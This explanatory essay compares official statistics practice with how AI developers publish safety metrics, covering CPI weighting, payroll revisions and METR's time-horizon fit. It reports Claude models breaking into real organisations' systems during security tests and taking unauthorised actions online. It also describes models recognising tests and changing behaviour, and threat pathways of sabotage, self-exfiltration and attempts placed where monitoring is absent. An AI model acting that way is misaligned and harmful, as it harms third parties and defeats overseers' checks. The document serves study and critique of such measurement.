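# What official statistics practice could teach public reporting of AI safety metrics

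## What are official statistics, and what counts as an AI safety metric?

Official statistics are figures that a public body produces under published rules on method, independence and confidentiality. Examples include the unemployment rate, the consumer price index and the census count. In most countries, a national statistical agency, such as the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics, produces most of these figures, and ministries and central banks produce much of the rest.

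AI safety indicators are newer than official statistics. Each is a published number or rating that describes an AI system's dangerous abilities, its misbehaviour, the safeguards around it or the incidents it has been involved in. The companies that build AI systems (developers) publish many of these indicators about their own products, and a handful of outside organisations publish others. These publishers share few rules for doing so. Statistical agencies have spent decades writing such rules for themselves, and some of them may also suit AI safety indicators.

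### How an agency makes a figure, and under what rules

To measure unemployment, a statistical agency interviews a sample of households. It asks each adult whether they worked last week, looked for work and could start a job soon. It then classifies them as employed, unemployed or outside the labour force, using a definition shared with agencies in other countries. The agency weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population, then divides the number of unemployed people by the number of people in the labour force. The resulting percentage is the headline figure in its release. The individual answers behind that figure are called record-level data, or microdata.

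Each of those steps involves a choice that could change the result, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone what the agency chose. Much of what follows is about ways to address this problem.

The broadest rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), a two-page resolution with ten principles. The UN Statistics Division, in *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, traces them to a 1991 conference of European statisticians, and the UN's Statistical Commission adopted them in 1994. Four of the ten bear directly on published figures. Agencies must choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, present their sources and methods along with the data, and keep individual records confidential and use them only for statistics. They may also comment publicly when somebody misreads or misuses a figure. The resolution states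 these principles only in general terms, without a test for good methods or a penalty for bad ones.

The European Statistics Code of Practice dates from 2005, and its current edition from 2017. *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), an anniversary notice from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, describes the code's 16 principles, which cover the institutions that produce statistics, the processes they use and the output they publish. Under the code, published figures should be objective, reliable, comparable and accessible, and the bodies that produce them should be professionally independent. Comparability matters more than in a purely national code because Eurostat has to compare figures from 27 member states and often add them up. A system of peer reviews backs the code. In November 2025, Eurostat's director-general, Mariana Kotzeva, spoke of an upcoming revision and said she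 wanted statisticians working on it to think urgently about how fast their surroundings were changing.

The most specific of the three is the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025). The office is the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, which must by law publish a code, and its notice *Refreshing the Code of Practice for Statistics* gives 30 October 2025 as the release date of the current edition, 3.0. Ten standards sit under three headings: trustworthiness (of the people and organisations), quality (of the data and methods) and value (to users). Below the standards come detailed practices, and many of these are things an outsider can check:

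- The producer lists releases in a 12-month calendar, gives the exact date and time four weeks ahead where possible, and normally publishes at 9.30 on a weekday morning.
- Before that, only people with a production, checking or operational role may see the figures, and the producer keeps a list of who they are. (Separate legal rules cover officials who see the final version early.) Ministers' statements stay out of the release.
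- The release explains strengths and limitations prominently, with estimates of error where possible.
- Users get notice of a planned change of method, and where possible a consistent back series, meaning earlier figures recalculated on the new basis.
- Corrections go out as soon as possible, with a clear account of their nature and scale.

The UK system also gives each figure a status. An *accredited* official statistic has passed an independent assessment against the code, and the regulator can remove its accreditation. Producers label a figure *official statistics in development* to warn users that it is still being tested.

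The British system still has problems. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) describes weak survey response, pressure on resources, and a National Statistician post that had been vacant for six months. Producers have not yet fully implemented edition 3.0 of the code. Suspensions and cancellations of accreditation have risen over the past two years, which the regulator takes as a sign that people treat the code seriously. That interpretation is a little convenient for the regulator, but it has some merit. Users of British statistics can at least find out that a particular figure has stopped meeting the standard.

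Organisations that do not produce official statistics can also use the British code. Its ten principles come in a general version for anyone who works with data, and the regulator runs a voluntary scheme for producers of other figures. The regulator mentions companies among the organisations that could use the framework, and nothing in the scheme's wording excludes AI developers. Under one of the principles, producers should not withhold or misrepresent statistics "due to political or commercial influence".

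### How a model's attempts become a score

An evaluation tests an AI model under set conditions to measure an ability or a tendency. Most safety evaluations concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task step by step with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

The tester assembles a set of tasks, runs the model on each (perhaps many times) and records every attempt. The record for a quiz question is the question and the answer, while for an agent it is a transcript of everything the model wrote and did. A grader then marks each attempt. The grader can be a human expert, another AI model, or a program that compares the answer with a key. Finally, the tester combines the marks into a score. The simplest score is an average, $S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$, where $N$ is the number of tasks and $s_i$ is 1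 if the model succeeded at task $i$ and 0 if it failed.

A developer can summarize records with an average or in other ways, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose an attack gets past a model's safeguards on 5% of attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times will get through at least once with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A developer could lead with either figure, and both would accurately summarize the same records.

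A model's score also depends on the settings used in the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to build a common format and public database for evaluation results. It cites two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for the same language model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and processes its answers. Other settings, such as the amount of randomness in the model's output and the number of samples, can also shift a score substantially, and leaderboards frequently leave them out. Reports also need to state whether a higher score is better, because 0.31 is a good result on a scale of toxic language but a poor one on a test of programming.

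### Where the results appear

A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports tests of a model when releasing it. For example, the *System Card* (2026) of 1 September from Anthropic, a large American developer, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

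A *risk report* is a developer's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, explains how risk reports and system cards fit together at Anthropic. A system card covers one new model, while the risk report covers the company's full range of models. If a new model is significantly more capable, the company has to discuss how it affects the previous risk report. These duties come from Anthropic's *safety framework*, its standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This is arguably more realistic, but it gives outsiders less to check, because they can't recalculate an overall judgement.

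An *evaluator* is a body outside the developer that tests models or reviews the developer's claims. METR (2026), an American research non-profit, published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. METR had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, under an unpaid agreement. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version, which comes from Anthropic's system card. METR discloses all this at the top of the page. Batzner and colleagues' database has a field for whether a result comes from the developer or an independent party, and a text written this way doesn't fit neatly into either category.

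### Four kinds of safety indicator

The figures in these documents measure different things, and a low number can be good in one case and bad in another.

**Dangerous abilities.** These indicators concern the harm a model could do, whether at someone's direction or on its own. Common subjects include help with biological weapons, skill at breaking into computers, and the ability to automate AI research. Automated research is a concern because a developer with such a model might advance faster than anyone could check the results. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. It also rated the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. The rating is given in words and rests mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on what the developer, Anthropic, told METR in a questionnaire and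 an interview.

**Misbehaviour.** These metrics measure what a model does when it ought to behave well. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, a predecessor of 5.1 and 5.2, it reported an overall level of misaligned behaviour from an automated assessment. Misaligned behaviour includes deception by the model and cooperation with a user who wants to misuse it. Anthropic described the level as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The comparison is useful but limited, because Opus 4.8 is also an Anthropic model.

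**Strength of safeguards.** These figures measure how well protections hold when somebody tries to get round them. One example is resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an AI agent will read and follow them. A natural indicator is the share of attacks that succeed. The Mythos 5.2 system card has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentator's review of the card. Safeguards need their own figures because they can differ even when the model is the same. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a test of raw ability could give the same result for both and leave readers with little idea of what the public can get Fable to do.

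**Real-world incidents.** An incident indicator counts harm or near misses in actual use. One source of such counts is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws heavily on news reports. Of the four kinds of indicator, this one is the most similar to official statistics on crime or road accidents. As criminologists know well, such totals depend on what people noticed and reported as well as on what happened. A system card can do little to fill this gap because it comes out on the day of release, before most of the use that could go wrong.

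### Where the two settings differ

A statistical agency measures other people's activity, whereas an AI developer measures a product it sells, usually with tests it has chosen itself. A government also has a stake in the inflation figure its own agency publishes, which is roughly why all three codes insist on professional independence, but the staff who compile that figure don't sell what they measure. AI testing does have an advantage over labour surveys, because an evaluator with access can run the same test on the same model again next week, while nobody can go back and interview households as they were last March.

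AI safety metrics are also harder to compare over time, because the models they describe are soon replaced. A country's unemployment rates for 2006 and this year measure the same thing, and most of their value lies in the comparison. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November, 69 days later. METR's observations on 5.2 date from 23 September, three weeks after the release of 5.1. Several models would be superseded within a 12-month release calendar like Britain's. Unlike an agency measuring unemployment, anyone who wants a series of AI safety metrics has to decide what it tracks, perhaps each developer's most capable model at a given date.

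One odd difference is that an AI system can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Anthropic tries to measure this, and cheema (2026) discusses the results from the Mythos 5.2 system card in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

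People also react to surveys, by refusing to answer or overstating their income. But their answers don't change whether they have a job, whereas a model that reacts to a behavioural test changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. cheema finds the 43% hard to interpret because of confusing wording and incomplete disclosure. The more serious complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A survey statistician who knows that respondents understate their drinking by a third can correct for it, but readers of the Mythos 5.2 card can't correct its misbehaviour figures, because they don't know how much worse (or, conceivably, better) the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

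## How should a headline figure be broken down?

Publishers of a misbehaviour rate could list the parts that make up the headline figure and the weight of each. Readers who can't correct the rate could then at least see how it was put together. Statistical agencies routinely publish this kind of breakdown for inflation. The arithmetic is simple and works almost unchanged for some AI safety indicators, but not for risk ratings in words, which get much of the press coverage.

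### How a price index adds up

The US consumer price index (CPI) tracks what urban households pay for goods and services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles it, divides the urban United States into 32 areas and household purchases into 211 categories, follows prices in each, and averages the changes. Categories on which households spend more get more weight. Let $w_i$ be category $i$'s share of the total cost of the basket at the start of a period, and $p_i$ the percentage change in its price since then. The percentage change in the whole index is

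$$P=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Each product $w_i p_i$ is the *effect* of a category, in percentage points. Dividing it by $P$ gives the category's *contribution*, or its share of the total change.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What are contributions and effects?* gives a worked example for rent in 2024. In July, rent made up about $719 billion of a basket costing about $9,382 billion, a weight of 7.66%. The rent index then rose from 420.577 to 422.223 in August, or 0.391%. Multiplying the weight by this increase gives rent's effect on the whole index, 0.030 percentage points. The whole index rose by 0.081%, so rent contributed about 37% of the increase, and if rents had not changed, the index would have risen by 0.051%. Contributions can be negative. If cheaper food takes 0.1 percentage points off an index that rises by 0.5% overall, food's contribution is -20%.

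The bureau publishes the weights, the change in each category and the total, which are all a reader needs to do this sum. Its *CPI Cost Weights Homepage* explains that it gives the weights in dollars as well as percentages because dollar amounts can simply be added up. This also lets users build their own indexes, such as one that leaves out rent. The bureau warns that their results may differ slightly from the official tables because it rounds the dollar total to the nearest hundred million.

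The Bureau of Labor Statistics holds the quantities in the CPI basket fixed between weight updates, so a change in what people buy can't move the index. Such changes can be large. According to the bureau, gasoline fell from 3.37% of household spending in 2019 to 2.57% in 2020. When a 12-month period spans a weight update, the bureau tells users to calculate the change in two parts, one before the update and one after, and within each part all the movement comes from prices.

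### When the mix of use changes

Few AI safety rates have a fixed basket. Suppose a developer publishes the share of all uses in which its model breaks the company's rules. Customers use the model in two ways, for chat and for agent tasks, and the numbers (which are invented) change between two releases as follows:

| | Share of use, before | Share of use, after | Violation rate, before | Violation rate, after |
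|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 50% | 90% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| Agent tasks | 50% | 10% | 2.00% | 2.50% |
| **All uses** | 100% | 100% | **1.05%** | **0.385%** |

The headline rate fell by 0.665 percentage points, or nearly two thirds, even though the model got worse at both kinds of work. The total fell because customers moved to chat, where violations were always rare. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the model had become much safer, and would probably credit the developer's training.

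A reader who has the whole table can split the change into two parts. Write $s_k$ for the share of use in category $k$ and $r_k$ for its violation rate, with a bar for the average of the before and after values and $\Delta$ for the change between them. Then

$$\Delta R=\underbrace{\sum_k \bar{s}_k\,\Delta r_k}_{\text{rate effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \bar{r}_k\,\Delta s_k}_{\text{mix effect}}$$

For the rate effect, chat's average share is 0.7 and its rate rose by 0.05 points, while agent tasks have an average share of 0.3 and a rise of 0.5 points:

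$$0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.5=+0.185$$

For the mix effect, chat gained 0.4 of all use at an average rate of 0.125%, and agent tasks lost 0.4 at an average rate of 2.25%:

$$0.4\times0.125-0.4\times2.25=-0.85$$

Worse behaviour raised the total by 0.185 points, and the shift towards chat lowered it by 0.85 points. Together they account for the entire fall of 0.665 points.

Using averages as weights is a convention. The rate effect would be +0.275 with the old shares as weights and +0.095 with the new ones, and the mix effect would change to match. Behaviour got worse under all three methods, but by different amounts, so a publisher should say which method it used. It should also publish the table so that readers can try all three.

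The total still accurately measures how often violations happen per use, which fell from 10,500 per million uses to 3,850. That fall is reassuring only if the amount of use stays roughly the same. If use tripled from one million to three million over the same period, the number of violations would rise from 10,500 to 11,550, so a breakdown ought to include volumes as well as shares.

A developer that doesn't want competitors to know how much of its business comes from agents could publish a total with fixed weights, as the CPI does. At a constant 50-50 mix, the rate in the invented example would rise from 1.05% to 1.325%, which fairly describes the change in the model's behaviour. Publishing the two separate rates would also show the deterioration without disclosing anything about the customers. With either method, outsiders would still need the real shares and volumes to work out how many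 violations occurred.

How finely to divide the categories depends on the size of the sample. "Agent tasks" could include both a two-minute file edit and a day of unattended work, and a shift from one to the other could change the agent rate even if the model behaved the same on each. Splitting the category fixes this but leaves fewer cases in each part. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 chats would contain one violation on average, and a rise from one to two would be little evidence that the rate had changed. Readers can judge whether the categories are too fine only if the publisher gives the number of cases along with each rate.

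### A rating that rests on claims

Nobody calculates a risk rating this way. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the danger from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as "low". This is the danger that a model with extensive access inside an organisation deliberately uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes severe harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm, including one in which a model sabotages safety research and another in which it copies itself out of the company and runs on somebody else's computers.

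The rating rests on eight numbered claims, most of them with a probability or a level of risk in words. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through how they fit together. Anthropic first divides the risk from these pathways into three types. Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and *context-dependent* if it would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss. For each type, the risk is the probability that the misalignment occurs ($q$), times the expected harm if it does ($h$), times the fraction of that harm that the company's precautions fail to stop ($u$):

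$$R_{\text{covered}}=\sum_{j=1}^{3} q_j\,h_j\,u_j$$

Five of the claims supply these terms:

| Type of misalignment | Probability and harm | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 5) |

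The other three claims support the whole argument. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act against the company without leaving signs that its checks would detect. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning the eight pathways leave out nothing important. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

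This is a real breakdown, and tidier than Anthropic's first attempt. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by one of the people behind that 2025 pilot, describes making a few dozen small claims and then writing a couple of pages of argument for each of nine pathways. The newer version numbers its claims, so a critic can at least say which one they reject. Mowshowitz, for instance, rejects Claim 6. If misalignment were pervasive and Anthropic still didn't know about it, its checks would already have failed, and it would be odd to count on them to limit the damage.

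But readers can't do the multiplication, because the terms are given in words. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean that precautions would stop 70% of the harm, while another takes them to mean 5% and 50%. The first gets $0.01\times0.3=0.003$ and the second gets $0.05\times0.5=0.025$, more than eight times as much. Both still have to put a number on the harm. Mowshowitz doesn't think there is a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

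The claims also depend on each other in a way that prices don't. Claim 3 draws on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Anthropic concludes "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each line alone, but "very unlikely" from all four together. That step is legitimate if the lines are reasonably independent. But the first and last both depend on the assumption that a badly misaligned model would have revealed its misalignment, which is roughly Claim 1. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. If the bureau gets the price of rent wrong, rent's weight of 7.66% limits the damage to the CPI, but nothing similar limits the damage from a mistake in Claim 1.

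Part of Claim 5 has the same weakness. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm would need many attempts, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one. As with repeated attacks on a safeguard, a small chance of detection per attempt adds up. This works only if the misses are random, because a model that can tell where it isn't monitored can make all its attempts there.

Even a breakdown in words lets readers catch inconsistencies they couldn't see from the overall rating alone. Total risk can't be smaller than any of its parts, and Anthropic rates one part, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low" in Claim 8. Mowshowitz points out that the total must then be at least "low". Anthropic nevertheless wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Either the company uses "low" more loosely in Claim 8 than in its overall rating, or the overall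 rating is wrong.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) put the equivalent risk at "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic still called it "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview, but higher than before. In August, the rating became "low".

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet. According to a cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.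 In both sets of tests, the evaluators had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised the rating, but it didn't say that they had refuted any of its claims. It concluded that the claims supported a rating of "very low" for the risk from the eight pathways, but that it would call the risk "low" out of caution because uncertainty had increased. The blog describes this as a precautionary increase that Anthropic doesn't think its formal reasoning requires.

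A higher risk is different from weaker evidence about the same risk. Someone whose estimate of the chance of a disaster rises from 1% to 3% thinks the danger has grown. If the estimate stays at 1% but the plausible range widens from 0.5–2% to 0.2–10%, they have mostly become less certain, although a range that widens mainly upwards also raises the average. The distinction matters because a higher risk is a reason for stronger safeguards, while weaker evidence is a reason for better tests. A statistics agency would publish a survey estimate and its margin of error separately, so that readers could see which had changed, whereas Anthropic's one-word rating combines the level of risk with the strength of the evidence.

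The stated explanation for the August change was entirely about uncertainty. This became harder to accept two weeks later, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. The company blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The alignment issues seem to be evidence about the models, not just about the quality of the tests. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so it may already have allowed for them, but readers cannot tell how much because none of the claims has before-and-after figures.

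Several other things changed between February and August, which makes the ratings harder to compare. The February rating concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, and the August one on two more capable models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. The February argument had four claims and the August one had eight, and they don't match up one to one. The February definition included harm that a model does inadvertently, such as corrupting safety research by mistake. Mowshowitz says the August definition excludes honest mistakes, which on its own should have lowered the rating. The August document also covers only the period up to 15 July, but the institute ran its tests between 25 and 28 July.

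The August document gives Anthropic's reason for the change, but readers cannot check or quantify it. Outside reviewers had little more information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could easily have fixed much of this problem by putting both judgements in its summary, "very low" based on the claims and "low" after allowing for uncertainty. It could also have restated February's rating under August's definition, much as statistical agencies link an old series to a new one.

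In a clearer example from the same document, Anthropic also changed its February rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters, so the reader knows which safeguard failed and for how long.

### Should there be one number at all?

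The cybersecurity blog calls the ratings the least interesting content in the August document and prefers the accounts of incidents, because those are specific enough for someone to prove them wrong. That objection applies to any summary. Composite scores, which add up measurements of different things, face the further objection that the choice of weights can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose that model A scores 90 for its safeguards and 60 for its behaviour, while model B scores 70 and 85. If safeguards count for 60% of the composite, A scores higher, by 78 to 76, but if they count for 40%, B scores higher, by 79 to 72.

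Averages can also hide the component that matters most. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmark results, put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On another test, which measures how often a model can find the cause of technical problems that Anthropic has already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not work on a range of general skills. The second result is far more relevant to anyone worried about AI that automates AI research.

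The case for a headline figure is that people who have to make decisions need something short. The US government uses the CPI to adjust tax brackets and eligibility for benefits, and it could hardly do that with 211 separate price changes. A company's board deciding whether to release a model has a similar need. If a publisher refuses to give a headline, journalists will find one. In August they chose the misalignment rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) put rising risks in its title, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributed the change to the incidents without mentioning that Anthropic thought its arguments still supported "very low". The Next Web complained that most of the coverage led with this rating when the gap in the biological filters was more serious. The episode supports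 both sides, since readers clearly wanted a headline, but the one they got drew attention away from something that may have mattered more.

The CPI can be a single number because its components are all measured in money and its weights come from what households spend. Some safety indicators are close to this. Violations per use can be combined across products, weighted by each product's share of use, if the violations are about equally serious. But there is no comparable basis for weighting a successful prompt injection against a useful hint about a pathogen. A composite of the two would reflect somebody's value judgements, and few readers would recognise that.

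For catastrophic risks, a short list of ratings, worst first, seems better than an average. An average would let good results on one danger offset bad results on another, even though safety from sabotage does nothing to prevent an epidemic. Anthropic's February summary came close, with four separate ratings. But a list works only if it covers each danger that matters, and in August offensive hacking had no rating of its own. The incidents showed up in the misalignment rating instead, and readers had to work out whether "low" meant that the models were more misaligned, better at breaking into computers, or just harder to be sure about.

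## What should happen when a published figure turns out to be wrong?

Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" was hard to interpret partly because the company didn't set the old and new judgements side by side. Statistical agencies constantly revise published figures, and the best-known case is the monthly count of US jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects its first figure to change, revises it several times on a known schedule, and keeps the earlier versions public.

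### One month's jobs, counted four times

The bureau asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they had on their payrolls in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. These employers account for about a third of payroll jobs outside farming. The first estimate comes out roughly three weeks later. *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, puts the response rate at just over 55% for the first estimate, about 91% for the second a month later, and above 93% for the third. The bureau then does not revise the figure again until the yearly benchmark.

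In its annual benchmark, the Bureau of Labor Statistics replaces its survey estimate for March with something close to a full count of jobs. The count comes mainly from the staff numbers that nearly all US employers must report to their state for unemployment insurance. These records cover about 97% of jobs, according to *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025), and the bureau fills in the rest from other sources, such as the board that runs railway pensions. The Congressional Research Service (2025) dates the practice to 1935.

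The bureau replaces only the March estimate with the full count. For the 11 months before March, it assumes that the survey's error built up at a steady rate. If March is 862,000 too high, the bureau subtracts eleven twelfths of that (about 790,000) from February, ten twelfths from January, and so on back to one twelfth (about 72,000) from the previous April. For the months after March, it adds the survey's monthly changes to the corrected level, with a new estimate for firms that have opened or closed. So even a benchmarked figure for a single month contains some guesswork, and nobody can tell from it when in the year the survey went wrong.

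The summer of 2025 shows how far a figure can travel. The table gives the change in jobs from the month before, in thousands, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' record of monthly revisions and, for the last column, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026):

| 2025 | First estimate | Second | Third | After the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 139 | 144 | 19 | 13 |
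| June | 147 | 14 | −13 | −20 |
| July | 73 | 79 | 72 | 64 |
| August | 22 | −4 | −26 | −70 |

Revisions to the May and June estimates, both published in the same August release, lowered the reported job count by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner that month (Washington Examiner, *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025*).

On 9 September 2025 the bureau published a preliminary benchmark revision of −911,000 jobs for March 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) gave February 2026 as the date for the final one. The final figure, published on 11 February 2026, was −862,000, or 0.5% of all payroll jobs. Over the previous ten years the average benchmark revision, ignoring its direction, had been 0.2%.

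That was one of several correct measures of the revision's size. With seasonal adjustment, which removes regular swings such as Christmas hiring, the revision lowered the March 2025 level by 898,000. It lowered the December 2025 level by 1,029,000, the source of "over a million". It lowered job growth during 2025 by only 403,000, from 584,000 to 181,000, because much of the overcount dated from before the year began. A publisher that reports the size of a revision therefore has to say which figure it revised. The bureau's release has a table with the old value, the new value and the difference for every month of the year, so readers can pick the one they need.

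The next revision looks smaller so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), published on 28 August, gives a preliminary revision of −79,000 to March 2026 employment. The official series won't change until the final figure comes out in February 2027.

### How large the revisions are, and which way they go

Two averages describe a run of revisions. Let $x_t^{(1)}$ be the first estimate for month $t$ and $x_t^{(3)}$ the third, over $n$ months:

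$$\text{mean revision}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(x_t^{(3)}-x_t^{(1)}\right)$$

$$\text{mean absolute revision}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|x_t^{(3)}-x_t^{(1)}\right|$$

The mean revision shows whether first estimates tend to be too high or too low, and the mean absolute revision shows how far they typically move in either direction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical information* gives the example of a year in which six monthly estimates are revised up by 50,000 and six are revised down by 50,000. The mean revision is zero and the mean absolute revision is 50,000. The first estimates that year were unbiased but not very precise.

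By February 2026, ten months of 2025 had both a first and a third estimate. A government shutdown had disrupted the autumn figures. All ten revisions were downward, from 1,000 in July to 160,000 in June, so the mean revision was −57,000 and the mean absolute revision was 57,000. Since 1979, the bureau's averages are +11,000 and 57,000. The 2025 revisions were therefore of ordinary size for the full record, though about twice as large as in the late 2010s. They were unusual in all being downward, which the mean absolute revision alone does not show.

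Somebody has to keep the old figures so that people can calculate these averages. Statisticians call a figure as it stood on a given date a *vintage*. An archive of vintages is a grid with a row for each month measured and a column for each date of publication, so a row shows how one month's figure changed and a column shows the figures available on one date. In the July 2025 column, the figures for May and June are 144,000 and 147,000, and in the August column they are 19,000 and 14,000. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis run archives like this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps its own table of first, second and third estimates, and its *Archived CES Benchmark Articles* lists its old benchmark articles by year.

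The columns matter when people argue about past decisions. Whether the central bank acted sensibly in July 2025 depends on the figures in the July column, even if they turned out to be wrong. The same would apply to a developer that released a model based on a score it later changed.

### Revisions and mistakes

In most cases, a change to a published figure is a planned revision if the original figure was correct under the producer's own method, given the data it had at the time. Otherwise, the change corrects a mistake. June's +147,000 was correct for the replies received by then, so the change to +14,000 was a revision.

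The bureau makes mistakes too. In 2019 it discovered that it had counted 16,000 railway jobs twice. It removed them from the series back to January 1990 and split that year's total change of −505,000 into 16,000 for the double counting and 489,000 for the ordinary benchmark revision. Its 2017 benchmark has a similar footnote about a data error that affected security guards and involved 3,000 jobs. These numbers are small in a workforce of about 150 million, but reporting them separately lets readers judge the survey by the benchmark revision and the staff's carefulness by the errors.

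By this test, the three AI cases that follow are all corrections of mistakes. The publishers handled the corrections fairly well, but none of the original figures came with a date for replacing it with better data.

### The penalty term in METR's time horizons

METR's *time horizon* measures how long a task an AI model can handle. Every task in its test suite has a length, which is the time a skilled human needs for it (or METR's estimate of that time). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR runs the model on about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and fits a curve to the results:

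$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is the slope, or how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. The 80% horizon depends on the same two numbers and equals $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

METR meant to choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. That means maximising the log-likelihood

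$$L=\sum_t w_t\big(S_t\log p_t+(1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\big)$$

where $S_t$ is the model's actual success rate on a task and $w_t$ is a weight that stops large groups of similar tasks from dominating. Until March 2026, though, the code maximised something else:

$$C\,L-\beta^2,\qquad C=10$$

The extra term is a form of *regularisation*, a common way to stop a model from fitting noise. It penalises steepness, so every curve came out slightly flatter than the data warranted.

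A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon for strong models and lowers it for weak ones. In an invented example, a strong model's results fix the curve at 80% success on two-hour tasks, with few harder tasks to constrain it beyond that point. With a slope of 1, the curve reaches 50% at $2\times4=8$ hours. With a slope of 0.9, it reaches 50% at $2\times4^{1/0.9}$, or about 9.3 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of eight-minute tasks, the same flattening lowers the 50% horizon from 2 minutes to about 1.7. A model in the middle has plenty of tasks on both sides of its 50% point, so its horizon barely changes.
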